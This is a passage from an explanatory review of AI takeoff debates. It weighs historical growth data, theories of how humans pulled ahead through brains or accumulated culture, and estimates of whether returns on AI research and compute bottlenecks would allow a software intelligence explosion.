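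The data are still good enough to show very large changes. Newberry uses the HYDE figures to put typical population growth at roughly zero for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% a year for farmers and 1% a year since industrialisation. Errors of 50% in a few population totals would not remove a tenfold difference in growth rates, but they could easily hide a gradual rise within the farming era.

### Garfinkel's test of proportional growth

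In 2020 Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He fitted the equation

growth rate of population = a × population^B

to population data from 10,000 BC onwards. This is Roodman's form of the growth equation, so B is 1 for proportional growth and 0 for exponential growth.

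With data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. The interval excludes strict proportionality but not exponential growth. As he added later observations, B did not become clearly positive until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made B positive for most of the period, but that result depended on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

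Including the industrial era makes B positive, but that doesn't show whether growth rose in separate jumps or along one accelerating curve. The same regression would also give a positive B if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year. The result would show only that growth had become faster and stayed faster, which nobody disputes.

Garfinkel also looked at regional studies that count archaeological remains by their radiocarbon dates. Most show bursts of population growth lasting up to a few thousand years, often followed by flat or falling numbers. The studies tend to link the bursts to the start of intensive farming. During the bursts, population grew about as fast as in the standard estimates for AD 1 to 1500, which looks more like separate episodes than a slow acceleration. But as the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out, people who change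 how they live also leave different remains, so an increase in remains may not mean an increase in population. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for this question.

The rest of his case for a few episodic changes comes from economic history. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, which limited how much each person could use. Chinese growth between AD 200 and 1800 seems to have come largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, with better machines playing a small part. Industry began in Britain even though China was similarly advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, which is surprising if population drives invention.

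Christiano replies that Europe was already unusually advanced by 1700, so a sudden change isn't needed to explain its lead. He also thinks a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies is a weak argument for a jump, unless something made all those features change together. Garfinkel accepts that the historians' accounts of this are not very satisfying, but most of them describe a fairly abrupt change.

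### Whether B has to be 1

Roodman thinks Garfinkel tested the wrong value of B, because growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. That estimate is also inconsistent with strict proportionality, but it still implies accelerating growth.

He also objects, as he did to Hanson's fit, that Garfinkel did not say how much random variation to expect. Any curve fits any data if the errors can be large enough. A proper test also includes checking whether the errors look random. If a curve predicts no growth after 1950 and population keeps rising, all the later errors fall on the same side, which suggests the curve is wrong.

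Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. He now says the accelerating curve would pass if accurate data for 5000 BC to AD 1700 gave a value of B that was not significantly below 0.5. But he still thinks Kremer's explanation should be tested only on data from before 1700, because its rivals also have growth rising after that date. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from data that include the industrial era, which is reasonable for extrapolating a trend but not for choosing between these explanations.

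Garfinkel is right about this, but his own result is weaker than it may sound, because a range from −0.2 to 0.5 is consistent with both exponential growth and a substantial acceleration. It suggests that the early data are uninformative, and he considers the two views about equally plausible on the data alone.

Christiano argues that growth accelerated during the farming era. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. With about 200 million people alive in AD 1, that implies only about 15,000 in 10,000 BC, far below the usual estimate of 4 million. So growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 2 million people in 10,000 BC, which is believable. The argument therefore depends on the population figure for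 AD 1, which Christiano provisionally agrees is too uncertain to support it.

### English productivity since 1250

England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from wages and population. As in Kremer's farming economy, wages fall as population rises:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

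The Black Death can be used to estimate α because it killed much of the population for reasons that had little to do with the economy. Comparing the change in wages with the change in population between the 1340s and the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. If the population halves, wages should therefore rise by 62% even without better ways of producing things, so only a wage change beyond that counts as a change in productivity.

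By 1630 wages and population had both returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. Later in the century they began to rise together, which in this equation can happen only if productivity rises too. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The most likely starting date is 1600, but in the simplest version of their model the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60%.

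These rates would show three steps even if growth had accelerated smoothly, because the model allows average growth to change only twice, once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810, and assumes it is constant otherwise. The estimates also don't rule out Kremer's slow early growth. His population data for 1200 to 1500 imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade, well within the estimated range of −1% to 2%.

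The results are harder to reconcile with a single break around 1800, because growth had begun about two centuries earlier. They give some support to Hansen and Prescott's idea that output sped up as production came to depend less on land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew 16% a decade after 1810 if they hold the importance of land and capital fixed, but 5% if they let land become less important as coal replaced firewood and draught animals.

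Even for England, the margin of error is large. In an earlier series, the economic historian Gregory Clark estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

### Growth by addition

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether productivity grows exponentially even within a growth mode. He finds that it rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage:

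A(t + τ) = A(t) + b·τ

Here A is productivity, τ is a number of years and b is the yearly addition. This is the growth equation with m = 0. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but half that rate forty years later, when productivity had doubled. Output per worker has still risen by increasing amounts, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital.

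Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to the years 1947 to 1983, and both matched the data equally well. When he used them to predict 1984 to 2019, the straight line came close and the exponential was much too high. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's. The same caution applies to the older data, since most of the evidence for the historical curves is how well they fit the past.

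Over longer periods, Philippon finds that the yearly addition changes at rare breaks. The table sets productivity in each country at 1 in 1890.

| Approximate break | Country | Yearly addition before | Yearly addition after | Growth rate at the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Britain | 0 | 0.0014 | from 0 to 0.35% |
| 1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.0058 | from 0.2% to 0.8% |
| 1930 | United States | 0.017 | 0.057 | from 1.0% to 3.3% |

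This is the clearest evidence here for separate jumps. However, the growth rate falls after each jump, whereas in Hanson's model it would stay constant. Philippon links the breaks to technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and estimates that the chance of a new break is about 0.5% to 1% a year.

The evidence is much better for the twentieth century than for the earlier breaks. For the years before 1890, Philippon has to infer British productivity from income per head, without figures for hours worked. Growth was also so slow then that straight lines and exponentials gave similar forecasts. He does not test a hyperbola, and an accelerating curve that rose in steps would also show roughly this pattern of larger additions at shorter intervals. The period since 1933 counts against such a curve, because the yearly addition to productivity in the United States has stayed about the same.

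### How both models can fit the same record

An accelerating curve and a series of exponentials differ greatly over the whole of history but only slightly within the farming era. Standard figures imply that world population grew roughly 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate would have risen by about two thirds over those 1,500 years, while under a single exponential it would have stayed constant. But if the figure for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, average growth could have been anywhere from 0.034% to 0.088% a year. An error in one population estimate can therefore be larger than the effect we are looking for, and Christiano thinks the real error could easily be greater than a factor of 1.5.

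Plagues, wars and good harvests caused real variation in growth, on top of measurement error. Christiano tried fitting curves to histories generated by models in which growth accelerates continuously but with random shocks. Two unrelated curves joined together could fit such a history well, even though the model had no break. Garfinkel's example of steady growth after 1700 shows the opposite mistake, in which a single jump gives a positive B and is taken for continuous acceleration.

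Hanson's three-mode curve has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three, so we would expect his curve to fit better even if growth had accelerated smoothly. The choice of axes also affects how the record looks. Roodman plots output on logarithmic axes, with time measured in years before 2050, and the farming and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves around a straight line. On ordinary axes, the same figures look like a long flat line that rises almost vertically at the end.

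The answer depends partly on how closely one looks. The economic historian Anton Howes points out that a single improvement, such as replacing ploughs with tractors, gives a boost that tapers off once everyone has adopted it. Such boosts look like smooth growth when many come close together and like jumps when they are far apart.

### Evidence that could separate them

Better population estimates for several dates between 5000 BC and AD 1500 would help most. Christiano regards the Chinese population series as the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could count as evidence by itself, and he thinks it fits a noisy acceleration reasonably well. He accepts that the case for continuous acceleration would be weaker if hunter-gatherer populations had no upward trend at all. But if 200 million farmers grew by 0.1% a year, a B of 0.55 implies that 5 million hunter-gatherers grew by only 0.013% a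 year. At that rate, their numbers would have doubled in about 5,000 years, which would be very hard to distinguish from no growth.

Genetic studies are a limited guide to past population numbers because they estimate effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity. This measure can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one group with better farming methods replaces another.

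Isolated regions are more promising because their separate histories count as separate observations. Kremer's regional comparison used only the levels regions had reached by 1500, but the timing of growth would be a better test. If larger populations produce more ideas, growth should have sped up earlier in the larger regions and kept speeding up within each one. If jumps had local causes, such as a change in climate or a new crop, they should have followed those causes regardless of the region's size. Archaeological counts could show the timing if researchers can correct them for changes in how people lived.

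### A law, a sample of jumps or neither

Roodman treats history as an accelerating curve and extends it into the future. Even if history does follow such a curve, the theory behind it gives a reason not to extend it mechanically. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and falling birth rates together explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries. We can't use the old curve to predict when AI workers might restart the acceleration.

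If history is a series of jumps, we have a sample of two or three. Garfinkel suggests that after two jumps, the chance of at least one more should be above 50%. That estimate doesn't include a date or a size, and the size depends heavily on which jumps we count. Hanson's speed-ups in world output are a hundredfold or more, while Philippon's last two breaks raised productivity growth only three- to fourfold. A similar break today would raise US productivity growth from about 0.7% a year to between 2% and 3%. That would be a historic boom, but growth would still be far slower than in an economy that doubles in weeks. At Philippon's estimated rate, the chance of such a break before 2100 is about 30% to 50%.

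The forecast for AI may not depend on either pattern. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the accelerating curve a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. He argues that his case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker without the curve but would mostly survive, because it rests on what growth models imply if machines do both research and production. He uses history mainly to answer people who think steady growth makes an explosion very unlikely, and separate jumps would answer them nearly as well. Christiano sums up the historical case for a takeoff as "maybe, maybe not", and looks to the technology itself for anything more definite. The historical record shows that growth rates can change enormously, but its figures are too poor to predict how fast an economy with self-improving AI would grow.

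## Did humans pull ahead through better brains or accumulated culture?

We have even poorer records of the rise of humans than of the rise of farming, but it resembles self-improving AI more than any other past jump does because it is the only one in which minds themselves changed. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split roughly six million years ago, and human brains are now three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees. People also learn from one another far better than chimpanzees do. This has allowed cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up across generations beyond what one individual could invent.

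The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If a somewhat better brain was enough to produce science and cities, a somewhat better AI might pull as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees. If shared knowledge was the main cause, the human jump may have been a one-time gain. Developers already train AI systems on much of what people have written, so AI starts with that knowledge and can't repeat the jump humans made when they began to accumulate it.

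Some evidence for culture comes from young children. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better on those that involved learning from others. Human adults would beat chimpanzees on all of these tests, but they have had decades of other people's knowledge to draw on. The comparison is imperfect, because a two-year-old's brain is far from fully developed.

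### Copying the best person imperfectly

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a group's skill changes when people learn by imitation. Suppose that N people practise a skill such as making nets. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most do worse. Let α be how far the typical copy falls short, and let β be how widely the results vary. (Neither is related to the α and β in the growth models.)

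Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. For this curve,

average = peak + 0.577β

expected best of N people = peak + β(0.577 + ln N)

The best person is therefore β ln N ahead of the average. The next generation aims at that person's level, and its peak falls short by α, so its average is 0.577β − α relative to the best. Adding the two steps gives

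change in average skill = β ln N + 0.577β − α = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves when this is positive, which requires

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

| α/β | Learners who surpass the person they copy | Population needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

At a ratio of 7, a population of 616 produces a learner who surpasses the best person about once every two generations, which is just enough to make up for what everyone else loses. A smaller group gradually gets worse at the skill, even though its members are just as clever. If many people learn from their parents instead of the best person, gains and losses both slow down, but the critical population stays the same.

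Variation helps in this model, because if everyone in a group makes the same mistakes, there are no lucky exceptions to copy. Population has a weaker effect than in Kremer's loop, where twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. Here, doubling the population adds 0.69β to each generation's progress, however large the group already is. Population size therefore matters most near the threshold, where it determines whether a skill survives.

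### Tasmania's lost tools

Henrich built the model to explain the losses in Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, long before the sea rose and left a strait 200 km wide. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool. Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

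Bone tools disappeared slowly. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen stone tools for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had vanished a few centuries earlier, and Tasmanians later refused with disgust the fish that European visitors offered them. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period.

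Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 people were learning any given skill, leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women had separate skills. In a group of that size, skills with an α/β above about 7.3 to 7.5 decay, and those below it improve. A skill with a ratio of 8 could have survived while Tasmanians belonged to a larger network but would have decayed once they were alone, while a skill with a ratio of 7 would have gone on improving. This could explain why simple tools got better as complicated ones disappeared. It could also explain why the lost tools never came back, because even if someone had reinvented the barbed spear, the next generation would have copied it badly.

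Other researchers suggest that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these weren't worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate, yet fished with nets and spears and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. There were also at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two tropical islands with little outside contact, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 groups of foragers.

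The comparison makes climate a poor explanation for the whole pattern. But nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools, so one can use the model to explain almost any loss by classing the lost tool as hard to copy. Henrich hoped experiments would provide these values.

The losses themselves are also in dispute. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review noting that the lost bone tools were simple and that Tasmanians later made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Some researchers also doubt that Tasmanians ever fished, since the fish bones could have come from seals' stomachs.

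### Tests of population size

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model to many groups that exchange members. They found that denser populations, or more migration between groups, could sustain more complex skills. Art and complex tools became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago. By the team's rough genetic estimates, Europe was then about as densely populated as Africa had been when such things first appeared there. A change in population could therefore explain the timing without any change in the brain.

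Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on ten Pacific island societies, whose populations and contacts are easier to establish. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had roughly five times as many kinds of tool for 250 times as many people, so the effect of population is real but weak, and roughly logarithmic. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but fewer kinds of tool than Tikopia, with 1,500.

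Farmers and herders fit the theory too. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 such groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. But better tools can also feed more people, so a correlation can't show whether the larger population or the better tools came first.

The population theory does worse among hunter-gatherers, the relevant case for the rise of humans. *Expanding the causal menu* cites several surveys in which the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of their tools better than population density does. It also quotes a review in which more than two thirds of the tests did not support the theory. This may be because a census of a band misses the neighbours its members learn from.

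Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the theory more broadly. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no archaeological data showing that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing, and they argue that the Tasmanian record contradicts the models. This is a good objection to treating population as the established cause, but much weaker evidence for better brains, since missing data on ancient populations leave both explanations open.

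In one experiment, participants built paper planes after seeing one, two or four planes made by earlier participants. Seeing more planes gave people better examples to copy, but flight distances improved only when they saw a single plane. The extra examples may have overloaded their memory. This tests the assumption in Henrich's model that learners always identify the best person and copy them, which real learners may find difficult. But people can improve a paper plane alone in a few minutes, and in his model population size has a large effect only on skills that are hard to work out alone.

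### Dating cumulative culture

If culture explains the human jump, it should have begun to accumulate before humans pulled ahead. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, tried to date this start by counting the steps needed to make stone tools. To estimate how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, they used tools made by other primates and by inexperienced humans, and stones that experimenters had chipped at random. These took one to six steps.

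| Period | Steps to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After about 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Only the last group clearly exceeds what individuals could achieve without building on earlier generations. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that hearths, wooden structures and stone blades fixed to handles also appear in the broad period that followed. The method can miss an earlier start, because wooden tools and ways of preparing food rarely leave traces.

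The date complicates any simple explanation. Brains had already grown well beyond the size of an ape's by then, so their early growth can't have depended on tools that no individual could invent, though it could have depended on simpler kinds of social learning. Farming began more than half a million years later, so cumulative culture did not immediately lead to fast economic growth. And if cumulative culture began before Neanderthals and modern humans separated, as Arizona State University says is possible, both groups had it but only modern humans survived.

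### Brains and culture as one loop

Brains and culture may have driven each other's growth. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, so it is a net advantage only if its owner has something useful to store in it. Culture provides that knowledge, larger brains hold more of it, and as it accumulates, even larger brains become worthwhile. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulated this loop for 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years, starting with 50 groups of ten individuals.

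In most runs, the animals ended up learning mainly for themselves. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a run as cumulative culture only if an average individual would have had less than a 0.1% chance of discovering the group's average knowledge alone. Reaching that point required several things at once:

- Individuals copied one another very accurately. If the animals began as social learners, an accuracy above 85% was often enough, but if they began by learning alone, it had to be close to 100%.
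- Their ancestors were already inventive, which gave the first imitators something worth copying.
- Knowledge brought enough extra food or safety to pay for a larger brain.
- The most knowledgeable individuals had somewhat more offspring than others, but only slightly. Stronger competition favoured individuals who learned for themselves.

These conditions may explain why only one surviving lineage has accumulated so much culture. When nobody knows much, imitation wastes time, so natural selection removes imitators before knowledge can build up.

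The simulated species also resemble real ones in some ways. Among those that relied on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.42 among the others and about 0.5 to 0.6 in real primates. Rival theories can also explain that correlation, for example by the mental demands of living in a large group. The simulation is better evidence that such a loop could work than that it produced humans.

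If it did, brain growth is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that hominid brains became better wired, because having more to learn makes extra brain tissue more valuable even if the wiring stays the same. We also couldn't give each cause a fixed share of the credit, since removing either one would eliminate most of the gain.

### Gains that happen only once

In 2013, Yudkowsky set out the case against his own position as a series of objections and replies. One objection is that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so whatever these two advantages explain about human achievements, such as landing on the Moon, can't also count as evidence for the power of a better brain.

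Communication would not have been enough without intelligence. Chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. But individual intelligence wasn't enough either, since no single person discovered electricity and built a power station. If the decisive step was becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all, humans have already taken it, and a smarter machine can't repeat it.

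Yudkowsky replies that people may be only 1% of the way past this threshold. A physicist can't copy a skill into a student's head, and the student needs years to learn part of it. AI systems might duplicate a thousand Einsteins and let them share their thoughts. On this view, culture explains the human jump, and a larger jump is still possible.

But the first 1% could have been worth more than the other 99%. Yudkowsky suggests that a thousand individuals who can pass on a little of what they know might outcompete a hundred million who can pass on nothing. It doesn't follow that a thousand individuals with perfect transfer could outcompete a hundred million who each pass on a little. As evidence on the other side, he cites the printing press, which seems to have been followed by larger gains than speech or writing brought. This evidence is weak because the industrial revolution came about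 three centuries after Gutenberg's press, and much else changed in between.

He considers a second possible threshold, the ability to think about anything that can be thought about. If people have passed it, a more general mind would gain little. He finds this less convincing because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra, which suggests that the human mind has not reached a limit.

Yudkowsky concludes that humans probably did cross some thresholds, but that it would be strange if a species so young and unable to redesign its own brain had crossed all the large ones. This argument gives good reason to expect further gains but little basis for estimating their size. He also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

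### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano accepts that humans rose suddenly but doubts that this tells us much about AI. In a 2018 argument quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020), he argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, not those that were good at technology or at accumulating culture. An ape that taught its neighbours would have helped the group but gained little itself. Small changes that would have made apes much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for a long time, until circumstances changed and selection began to favour them.

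AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. If a small change makes a system much more useful, they have a reason to find it early, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly continuously. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the analogy of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and improves very quickly because years of physics have prepared them for it. Someone who measured only their algebra would see a sudden jump, though their progress in physics had been steady. The reader's point is that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, not that it was a poor optimiser.

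Ngo offers several replies. Culture may become valuable abruptly whatever selection favours. If each learner copies a skill successfully with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average for

1 / (1 − p) learners

At 90% accuracy that is 10 learners, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100, so a small improvement in copying can keep knowledge alive much longer. A commenter objects that skills differ in difficulty, so each might cross its own threshold at a different time and the total could still rise smoothly.

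Developers may also overlook simple, powerful ideas. Many AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. If computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, the idea may produce a larger jump when someone tries it. And developers can select only for what they can measure. If they train AI on tests that are easy to score and hope that broader abilities follow, those abilities could appear as abruptly as human culture did. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

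These replies suggest that a sudden jump is possible, but they don't show that human evolution is good evidence for one. Christiano's argument also doesn't imply slow progress. Ngo notes that the continuous rise Christiano expects is much faster than most mainstream forecasts predict.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives a related reason to set the precedent aside. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead when they found a way to pass on much more of what they learned before they died, and that AI has no such bottleneck because developers can save what a system has learned. But many animals also learn from their parents, so it is unclear why other species did not exploit such a large gain. The simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest the reason is that copying helps only when there is already something worth copying.

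### AI systems that copy themselves

A developer can copy an AI system exactly. In Henrich's model, this sets the copying loss α to zero, so there is no critical population below which skills decay. But exact copies also have no variation, so β is zero too, and progress requires the copies to try different things.

Suppose that people have a β of 1 and an α of 7, while AI copies lose no skill in copying (an α of 0) and vary a tenth as much as people (a β of 0.1). A thousand people then gain about 0.5 units of skill per round, and a million AI copies gain about 1.4. The copies outnumber the people a thousand to one but progress only about three times as fast per round. Their larger advantage might be speed, since a round takes them hours or weeks instead of a human generation.

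If culture made the difference and people already get most of its benefits, copying AI systems would add workers but little else. AI would start with humanity's written knowledge and then have to extend it through research, without a second jump. If people are barely past the threshold for accumulating culture, AI systems could gain a lot by pooling what they learn, even if no single system became smarter. Pooling would take more than copying, because two copies that train separately end up with different changes to their networks, and merging these without damaging either can be difficult. The copies can always exchange written notes, as people already do.

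If better brains made the difference, the warning sign would instead be a large rise in many abilities at once after a modest improvement in an AI system's design or size. This should happen even in a single copy with no new knowledge to draw on. If brains and culture improved each other, we should expect something in between, with better systems producing knowledge that developers use to train still better ones. AI systems don't face the limit that the birth canal places on human brain size, though computing power and the cost of experiments still limit how large they can be.

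If Christiano is right, many useful but limited systems will come before any that transform the economy. Language models have followed that pattern so far, and each generation has had more customers than the last. Chimpanzees showed no comparable series of steps, so someone watching apes would have had much less warning that humans were about to pull ahead.

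## Are the returns on AI research high enough to sustain acceleration?

AI developers keep records of their staff, computers and results, so researchers can begin to measure the loop that the growth models describe. They can't do this for early humans, because nobody recorded the resources that went into evolving better brains or building up a culture. Three claims about the AI loop need separate evidence: that AI does much of the work of AI research, that AI progress has become faster, and that the loop sustains itself. The loop sustains itself only if progress would keep accelerating with human staff and computing power fixed. AI could write all of a company's code without making the company's models improve any faster, or double the pace of progress once without causing further acceleration.

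### Estimating r from past progress

The returns to research effort, r, determine whether fully automated research would accelerate, but researchers have to estimate r from years when people did the research. If algorithmic efficiency grew at a steady rate in those years, the growth in research effort must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. In the research equation, this means

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of efficiency

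and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than that number has grown.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, including 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. Epoch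 AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies similar methods to computer chess, which has unusually detailed records of progress. Tadepalli lists the chess estimate as 0.83.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because ideas spread between fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The estimate of r for language models can therefore be above or below 1, depending on how one counts the inputs.

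Progress is just as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold for small language models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, r ranges from 0.4 to 2.1.

Tadepalli uses a central estimate of 1.07 for returns on efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to an intelligence explosion. That share rose from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

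All these estimates come from years when developers were training ever larger models. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. With computing power fixed, such improvements might be worth much less, so Chan and colleagues think past estimates of r are too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some earlier analyses used low estimates of software progress, an error that would make their estimates of r too low.

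### Older industries

Older industries have needed more and more research effort to sustain the same growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The paper found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

This shows that a research team of fixed size would make slower and slower progress, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. The density of chips doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. For the US economy as a whole, r was only 0.32, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used. Because r varies so much, we can't take its value for AI research from another industry.

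Both figures are also too high for the question about AI. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment, but Chan and colleagues note that r is lower if the number of researchers grows and their equipment stays the same.

Chip research did not explode despite an r of about 5, because better chips did not replace the people who designed them. A high r leads to acceleration only if the technology can do its own research.

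### Can thinking replace experiments?

In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow enormously while the computing power for their experiments stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which thinking and computing power each have a constant weight in research. They put computing's weight at about two thirds, after some adjustments, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research. If only the thinking grows, r falls to a third of its estimated value, giving 0.42 for computer vision and 0.63 for language models. This reduction is a more serious problem for an explosion than the noise in the data, because it pushes every central estimate below 1.

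The weights need not stay constant, however. If thinking can easily replace experiments, AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power by choosing their experiments better. Whitfill and Wu tested this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The more easily one input replaces the other, the more a laboratory should respond by using extra computing power per researcher:

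ln(computing power ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, is 2.58. At that value, thinking easily replaces computing power, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

The answer reverses if experiments have to grow with the largest models. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it near full size. The relevant input is then not computing power but the number of large experiments it can pay for:

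number of large experiments ∝ research computing ÷ computing used to train the largest models

Computing became cheaper per unit, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as we would expect if experiments had no good substitute.

With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. For any σ below 1, an explosion on fixed computing power would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and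 Wu find this implausible, because even a fixed team of people would then make accelerating progress.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not be affected, but it could be if the true ratio changed over time. The higher estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. In one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it from above 1 to below 1.

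Research may speed up a lot even if experiments hold it back. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case, corresponding to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster with no more computing power than today.

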